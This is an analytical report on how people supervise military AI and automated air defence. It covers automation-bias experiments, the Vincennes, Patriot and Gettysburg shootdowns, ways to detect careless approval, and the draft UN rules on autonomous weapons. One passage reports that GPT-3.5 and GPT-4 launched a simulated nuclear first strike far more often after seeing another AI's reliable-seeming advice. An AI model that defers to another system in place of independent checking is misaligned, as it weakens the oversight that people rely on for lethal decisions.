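The 48% is a poor guide to how well these people normally plan, for reasons Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants knew air operations, but the organisers also asked them to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange electronic signal. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. They also worked with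 unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and written briefing so that its software could read them. Comparing the best of several tools with people in general also favours the machines.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but planning software had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. People added the effects of weather manually, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps toward an order that forces can carry out.

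For supervision, the main gap is that the published results don't show how often officers caught a bad plan. The 97% describes only the plans, and at that rate an officer would see a bad one about once in every 33. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust because it gave her a good starting point.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons to them and the third wrote plans. A captain said his team completed five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one task had taken a week earlier (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91% of the time, and the officers would have about ten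 minutes per task to notice an error. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the lead scientist of a later sprint, who said a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention, but Henley gives no error rates. Commanders could have operators use that attention to check the tools' work or to take on more tasks.

### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues call the person's mistake an error of omission in the first case and an error of commission in the second. For example, a driver makes an error of omission by failing to brake because the car gave no warning, while a Patriot operator makes an error of commission by firing at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile.

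People can trust machines too much even when they have plenty of time. Britain's Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The people responsible had years to ask whether hundreds of branch managers were really stealing, but they kept trusting the software.

One experiment recreated something like Stanislav Petrov's position during the false missile warning of 1983. In an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a military AI system, though Tao had written it.

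After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. The results depended on what people had seen before:

| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
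| AI advice that had been plainly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The effect is large, but it comes from small groups. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 11 people launched in one group and three or four in each of the others. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise, and nobody faced real consequences. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so people might have deferred as readily to any credible adviser. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether haste made the bias worse.

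Tao also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither launched without advice, but after reliable advice GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, but the result is still a reason to doubt that one AI system will independently check another if it can see the other's answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a similar willingness to defer in two experiments on telling enemy fighters from civilians. Participants made an identification, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants reversed their identifications after the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

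How far people defer to AI seems to depend on how much they know about it, but not linearly. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it raises confidence faster than understanding.

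Military training may help people supervise machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. This is some of the best evidence against assuming that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends. But people at an academy don't have a commander waiting for an answer, and their good judgement can't correct senior officers' bad decisions about which system to buy or how to use it.

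People's reports of their own trust are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often wrote that they distrusted a robot's moral advice, and none described following it blindly. But someone influenced by the advice might sincerely believe they had reached the answer alone.

### What time pressure adds

An older study of army command teams, *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, varied the time pressure directly. Fan, McNeese and colleagues recruited 26 officer cadets and four sergeants to protect part of a simulated city from bombs, hostile crowds and insurgents. In half the teams, one person handled intelligence and another sent out units. In the other half, a software agent called R-CAST handled intelligence and a second agent advised the one remaining person. The agents matched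 each situation to stored examples from military experts, so they were much simpler than today's AI agents.

Each of the 20 teams played nine ten-minute scenarios. The researchers changed how often new reports arrived and how many targets were active at once. Average scores fell as the reports came faster:

| New reports every | Two people | One person with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4.75 | 5.73 |
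| 10 seconds | 3.21 | 3.86 |
| 5 seconds | 2.02 | 2.83 |

The agents helped at every speed, but both kinds of team still lost at least half their score between the slowest and fastest reports.

Fan and colleagues found signs of over-reliance on agents in a side task, in which the person sending out units had to mark any school, hospital or religious building near the target. When the number of active targets rose from nine to 12, the share of buildings missed rose from about 26% to 38% in teams with agents but fell from about 61% to 54% in all-human teams. The researchers think that people with agents had stopped judging for themselves where targets were moving. These people did not know that the agent's advice did not account for the delay in its location data.

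The teams with agents still missed fewer buildings overall, so over-reliance reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from giving good advice and how much from replacing a hurried colleague with software, because the agents did both.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes a 2021 laboratory experiment with about 45 people, in which time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Most of the added mistakes were missed targets. People were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). An aid can therefore make a search worse, though the effect depends on how good the aid is.

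In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in front of them. In each session, they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. Some of them might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI's advice.

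Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. It made them worse, in that the final estimates were further from the truth, and it increased the experts' reliance on the AI. Researchers often measure such reliance as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI suggest 60% and settles on 40% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it completely. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as good as the expert, so relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. In this experiment, the experts gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimates, and more when they were in a hurry.

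Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more, and another in which they relied on it less. People may rely on it more when they don't have time to check its advice, and less when they don't have time to read it. There is better evidence that time pressure makes people less accurate. Whether it also makes them defer more to the machine probably depends on the task.

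### Losing track, losing skill and losing trust

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People develop it naturally while carrying out a task, but those who only monitor a machine have to maintain it by watching. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, people who monitor notice failures later, take in information more passively and need time to work out the state of the system before they can act. More automation usually improves routine work and lowers the workload, but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. The time available is often a better predictor of how well people take over than their experience is.

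Richard and colleagues point out that when an AI agent passes on its account of events to each new watch, it mixes what sensors observed with what it inferred. An officer who has to take over quickly then can't tell which parts to trust.

Skills can also fade if people rarely use them. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures, which are the skills a supervisor needs most.

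A study at four Polish clinics by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that doctors' performance without AI can decline quickly once they start using it. Before the clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

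False alarms cause the opposite problem to automation bias. After enough of them, people learn to respond slowly or not at all. This is partly sensible, because the next alarm is probably false too, but it puts them at risk when an alarm is real. Airline pilots take the same kind of risk when they ignore collision-avoidance commands that seem unnecessary.

Distrust can also make people give up a useful machine. The War Zone reports that in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. He may have been right. Raising the alarm threshold to win such users back reduces false alarms, but the machine then misses more threats, and people who assume that no alarm means no threat will miss them too.

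### Why approval becomes routine

Checking a machine becomes less rewarding as the machine improves. Suppose checking a recommendation takes two minutes. If 20% of recommendations are wrong, a careful officer finds an error every ten minutes on average. If only 1% are wrong, the officer finds one every three hours and 20 minutes on average, and spends the rest of the time confirming that the machine was right.

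People are also worse at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simple version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. When a machine makes fewer mistakes, the person supervising it may therefore miss a larger share of them.

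A fast pace also makes supervision harder, as when software suggests targets faster than analysts can check them. Richard and colleagues point out that a system that continuously reassigns tasks produces the most output when events move fastest, which is also when people have the least time to stop each mistake.

An organisation can't detect careless approval from the approval rate alone. The two crews below are invented, and neither ever rejects a correct recommendation:

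| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Attentive crew, good machine | Inattentive crew, worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong ones the crew rejects | 27 | 27 |
| Wrong ones the crew approves | 3 | 173 |
| Approval rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The first crew catches 90% of the machine's mistakes and the second catches 13.5%. Anyone who saw only the approval rate, or even the number of rejections, would think they were equally careful. The 97% approval rate among users of Claude Code could likewise come from good proposals, careless users, or both.

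*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids the problem by defining reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring this requires the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject. Calculating either share requires knowing which advice was wrong. Richard and colleagues want organisations to record each rejection and the reason for it. This would help, but it would miss the 173 mistakes that nobody noticed. To find those, an organisation has to review a sample of approved decisions later or plant mistakes of its own.

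### Remedies and what they cost

#### Training on machine errors

In Tao's experiment, seeing the AI fail once, which took less than two minutes, cut the launch rate from 31.4% to 9.1%. No other remedy here has so large an effect in so little time. But people who have just seen a machine fail might also dismiss a correct warning, and the experiment didn't measure how many would, because the warning in its last crisis was wrong. The effect may also fade after months of reliable service.

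In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial plant with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had experienced rare failures in training checked the adviser's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely.

#### Showing reasons or confidence

Designers can show users what the machine based its advice on, or how sure it is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw more of the machine's reasoning told good advice from bad more accurately and reached correct decisions faster. Telling them whether the machine was somewhat or highly confident did not improve their accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 study of people choosing between uninhabited vehicles, reports that showing reasons had a small to medium benefit in earlier experiments (0.43 standard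 deviations).

An earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also describes studies in which people accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones more often when the machine was more transparent. Richard and colleagues are more cautious because some designs add to the user's mental load and the effects vary between tasks.

Fluent explanations from a language model may do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower.

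These findings are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on whether a person can check it. An officer can verify that a radar reading is 40 seconds old, but a well-written paragraph about why a target is probably hostile may only make the claim sound more plausible.

#### Asking for the person's judgement first

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's can't simply copy it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, using 199 participants. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

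In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to having people record a provisional judgement before they see an AI's advice. Among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They became more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Having officers write their own plans first also gives up much of the machine's speed. In DASH-3, each decision would have taken about 19 minutes instead of one. Officers could instead be asked only for the most important fact, such as whether friendly aircraft are due in the area. That might take ten seconds, but it would catch only errors related to that fact.

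#### Planting faults

Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, then notify the screener that it was a test. This keeps screeners used to finding things and measures how often they do. In experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the number people missed. The practice also led to more false alarms, because people became more willing to report a target.

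A command centre could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If officers caught 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. At two minutes each, the tests would take up 100 minutes of officers' attention. The centre would need far more tests to detect a gradual decline, or to measure performance separately for night watches and busy periods.

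The planted faults must also resemble the machine's real mistakes, or officers will learn to spot only the fakes. During live operations, an officer who approves a planted fault could set off a real order, so the software has to block that order however the officer responds. Planting faults in exercises avoids that danger, but officers who know they are in an exercise may pay closer attention than usual.

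#### When there is no time to supervise

None of these remedies works if the person has only a second or two to respond. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person supervise the machine in such cases can create a false sense of security and may add to the load on someone already under stress. In her example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the right angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but watch closely.

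## What caused the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns?

Two well-documented cases show how crews behave when, unlike volunteers in an experiment, they expect a missile to hit them. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one. The lessons seem opposite, because the Vincennes crew acted against largely correct data from their machine, while the Patriot crews went along with a machine that was wrong.

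### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft both used. The Airbus was heading for Dubai with 290 people aboard and was 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared what the crew remembered with what the ship's Aegis system had recorded:

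| Time (UTC) | The aircraft in the Aegis recordings | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles away, at about 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A sailor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that this may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
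| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in the minute, a sailor starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers turns the firing key, and two missiles leave the ship |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet and killed everyone aboard. The recordings show an airliner climbing steadily along its assigned route and sending a single transponder code, of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. The Vincennes crew believed the plane had sent a military code associated with Iranian F-14s and was diving towards them.

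The military code probably came from another aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query and reads the coded replies from a chosen area. The operator selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, but he had to move the area by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

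The false reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came mainly from a sailor whose own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the sailor read out the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship and others heard it as altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The recordings show the aircraft at that height only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

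The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To check it, someone had to read the numbers on a console and compare them over several seconds. The air-defence officer beside Rogers had such a console but passed on the report without looking. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air defence, to the seat next to him. That left an officer who had not finished qualifying in charge of the ship's air-defence team, which removed a possible double check.

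According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, someone checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The ship turned hard to aim its working gun, which sent books and equipment flying. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

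The inquiry supports Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis worked correctly, but not their claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis had the right height, speed and code, but its operators could not tell an airliner from a fighter by radar. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. The track was already labelled as an assumed enemy before anyone mentioned an F-14.

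For this reason, Crowe thought the crew's mistakes had probably made no difference, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The order of events supports Crist and Fogarty, because Rogers already believed he was facing an F-14 when he held fire at 20 miles, and the reported descent was the main new information after that. But the aircraft was also getting too close for him to wait much longer, so he might have fired anyway.

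The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship because of its projected path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and earlier experience. Two of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular pilgrim flight. This suggests that another crew could have read the situation correctly, but unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

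The ship's report after the engagement also repeated the crew's errors about the airliner's altitude and descent, and Crowe told the public that the airliner had been diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all of this, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. But the US military was investigating itself, and Fogarty's inquiry did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, although its warnings had placed it in international waters. Explaining why the ship was fighting a gun battle there requires a timeline that starts before the airliner took off.

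### Patriot's two false missiles

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing factors, including:

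- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and were so broad that a jet descending to its base could match them.
- The Tornado's IFF did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
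- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The people who planned the return routes had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had a strong reason not to wait because they believed a missile was heading for their own radar.

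The failures were also partly connected. The British board thought the missing communications links might have made it harder to obtain the IFF codes. One cause could therefore have weakened two safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The US investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so stricter compliance with them would not have saved the Tornado.

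On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The launchers were by then on standby, which gave a person another chance to refuse a launch but no new evidence on which to decide. Narrowing the criteria that the Tornado had matched would not have helped either, because this time the system reported a ballistic missile.

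The missile track was false and, according to Hawley, came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The director at battalion headquarters either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When he ordered the launchers to ready status, one battery fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and homed in on the F/A-18.

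An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, saying he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley dismisses this as hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. It is hard to judge between them without knowing what the director's screen showed in those seconds, because evidence can be somewhere in a system without reaching the person who needs it.

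The British board's reviewer later recommended an IFF check after take-off for every aircraft and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put similar incidents into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Similar incidents continued in tests of new Patriot software.

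### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human, and attribute much of the difference to training and organisation.

The evidence is strong in the Army's case. Its official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and criticised its operating philosophy, displays and software. Critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Hawley adds that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews.

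The evidence of the Navy's caution is weaker. Aegis ships do assign several people to identify a track, but one of the main documents Kahn and colleagues cite is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. It warns that IFF may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the contact doesn't reply correctly, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A sailor who follows this advice distrusts the equipment and still prepares to shoot. Following the manual therefore requires more human judgement without necessarily making the crew slower to fire.

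The crews also faced different circumstances. The Vincennes had a large team and seven minutes to decide, but it was also fighting a surface battle. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and poor communications. Patriot crews also had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave even less time. Training and policy probably contributed to the Army's errors, but one or two accidents in each service are too few to show how much.

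### Would more or less trust have helped?

On the Vincennes, Rogers decided to fire based on information that other people had got wrong. A person probably also decided to fire on the Tornado. The British account describes the crew deciding to launch, which fits Patriot's semi-automatic mode, although it does not name the mode. The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of an automatic launch, and it happened after commanders had added a human step. Requiring a person to approve each shot would therefore have changed little in at least two of the three shootdowns.

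Trusting the machine would have been disastrous with Patriot, which twice reported a missile that was not there. Even on the Vincennes, the result would have depended on the rule Captain Rogers gave the machine. A rule to fire only at low, fast objects that sent no transponder reply would have spared an airliner at 13,000 feet. A rule to fire at anything within 20 miles still labelled as an assumed enemy would have destroyed it sooner than Rogers did.

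A simple model shows why neither slogan works everywhere. Suppose a friendly or civilian aircraft comes within range. Let m be the chance that the machine wrongly treats it as a threat, c the chance that the crew accepts that mistake, and h the chance that the crew shoots even though the machine was right. A fully automatic system shoots wrongly with probability m. With a crew in charge, the probability is

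mc + (1 − m)h

Let m be the chance that the machine is wrong, c the chance that the crew accepts its mistake, and h the chance that the crew fires wrongly when the machine is right. The crew makes a wrongful shot less likely only if h is below m(1 − c)/(1 − m). If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times and the crew catches half its mistakes, the crew must make fewer than about one mistake of its own in 2,000. If the crew catches only a tenth, the limit is about one in 10,000. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the machine's mistake, while the Vincennes crew made a mistake of its own.

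Requiring both the machine and the crew to agree before firing reduces the probability to mc, which is never higher than m, but either one can then block a shot at a real missile. The two must also have different evidence. In all three shootdowns, the person deciding heard a conclusion, such as "F-14" or "anti-radiation missile", without looking at the data behind it. An independent check of the altitude might have prevented the first, and a working IFF reply would have prevented the second.

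### What the accident record leaves out

One accident disproves the claim that human approval always prevents wrongful shootdowns. But accidents don't show how often approval works, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator doubts an aircraft's label, checks again and holds fire.

According to Hawley, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. This rate of 18% is one of the few published, but with so few cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The count is also questionable because Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. And a rate per engagement is a poor measure of the danger to a pilot. To estimate that danger, investigators would need to know how many times friendly aircraft flew within a battery's reach. If this happened a million times and the system wrongly classified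 one flight in 100,000, it would still produce ten false targets in the war.

According to the Vincennes inquiry, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A crew used to this pattern would expect an aircraft worth challenging to be military, even though well over a thousand airline flights crossed the area each week. The figures do not show how many airliners crews suspected and then cleared.

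Records of near misses would fill part of this gap, but most near misses are known only from anecdotes. Hawley mentions reports of Patriot close calls in the 1991 war. The Register quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" One inquiry did record a different kind of near miss, in which a British Airways flight followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly hit another airliner in June 1988.

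A general claim about the kinds of mistake people make has better support. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defence, drawing on research from other fields. After the 2003 losses, he says, a senior technical investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. This account comes from Hawley himself, but a warning written 11 years beforehand is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards. He does not claim to predict when such errors will happen or how often.

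### Inquiries since 2025

The Navy's 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown, released in December 2025, appears to be the only full public inquiry into a recent air defence error of this kind. The shootdown again involved Aegis, in a service that still leaves firing decisions to people. The people relying on IFF did not know it was failing, as with the Tornado in 2003, and people expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly, as on the Vincennes in 1988. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, were working (Air Force Times).

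The network had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". An air defence briefing for that night had not been fully approved or fully distributed. According to The War Zone, the ship had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

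Unlike many older accident reports, the investigation also counted errors that did not end in a hit. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, but it blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, including the disciplinary ones, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the remedies match the causes.

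Two later friendly-fire incidents, both during the war with Iran, are weaker evidence about automated air defence. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six aviators survived. Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that this finding is preliminary and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

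## What do laws and standards require before a machine may act alone?

The armed forces changed their training and equipment after the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns had killed people. Laws and safety standards are supposed to work earlier, by setting conditions that a machine must meet before anyone lets it act alone. For weapons, governments have mostly argued about words such as "predictable" and "reliable", while aviation and industrial safety rules set numerical requirements.

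### Four properties of one weapon

Predictability is how well the people responsible for a system can anticipate what it will do in given circumstances and what effects it will have. Reliability is how consistently the system performs as intended under stated conditions. A system is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did and how it came to do it. It is explainable if they can understand the reasons for its output.

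A hypothetical small drone circles over an area for two hours and dives into the first air-defence radar it recognises. In tests, it hit a radar on 98 flights out of 100. A commander sends it over an area with five radars, one of them next to a clinic. The drone will attack whichever radar switches on first, and the commander doesn't know which that will be. If all five are equally likely to switch on first, the chance of an explosion beside the clinic is about one in five, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

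| Property | What people need to know | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | What it will strike, and when | Poor: the target depends on which radar switches on first |
| Reliability | Whether it performs as its designers intended | Good: 98% in tests |
| Traceability | What it sensed and did | Good, if it transmits its records before it explodes |
| Explainability | Why it took an object for a radar | Possibly poor: the record may show only a confidence score |

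Weapons are also often unreliable but predictable. An old artillery shell may fail to explode one time in five, but gunners know roughly where it will land and what it will do if it works.

The commander can make the drone more predictable without changing its software, by redrawing the search area so that the clinic is well outside it. Predictability depends on the orders and the surroundings as well as the machine, which is why much of the proposed international law limits how armed forces use these weapons.

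### The UN experts' draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 writing "elements" of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode would seem to fall within the definition.

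The draft would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the laws of war require in the circumstances. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself
- prevent it from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without a person, including by learning as it goes
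- make sure that it can be deactivated in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The first measure would limit the imaginary drone to one strike, on a radar, within two hours and inside a set boundary. The second would stop it from learning in flight to treat any vehicle with a tall antenna as a radar. The second measure would still allow small changes, and the draft doesn't define "significantly".

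The deactivation measure is weaker than it looks because an "and/or" joins its two parts. A weapon that disables itself after two hours would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon during those two hours. This makes the rule workable for a submarine that is out of radio contact, but a state could also comply while leaving people unable to intervene at any point in the mission.

The December text required testing and training but used none of the four terms. The terms had been restored by the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. Human Rights Watch welcomed them in its statement at that session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and urged states to keep the limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave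 that to later negotiations.

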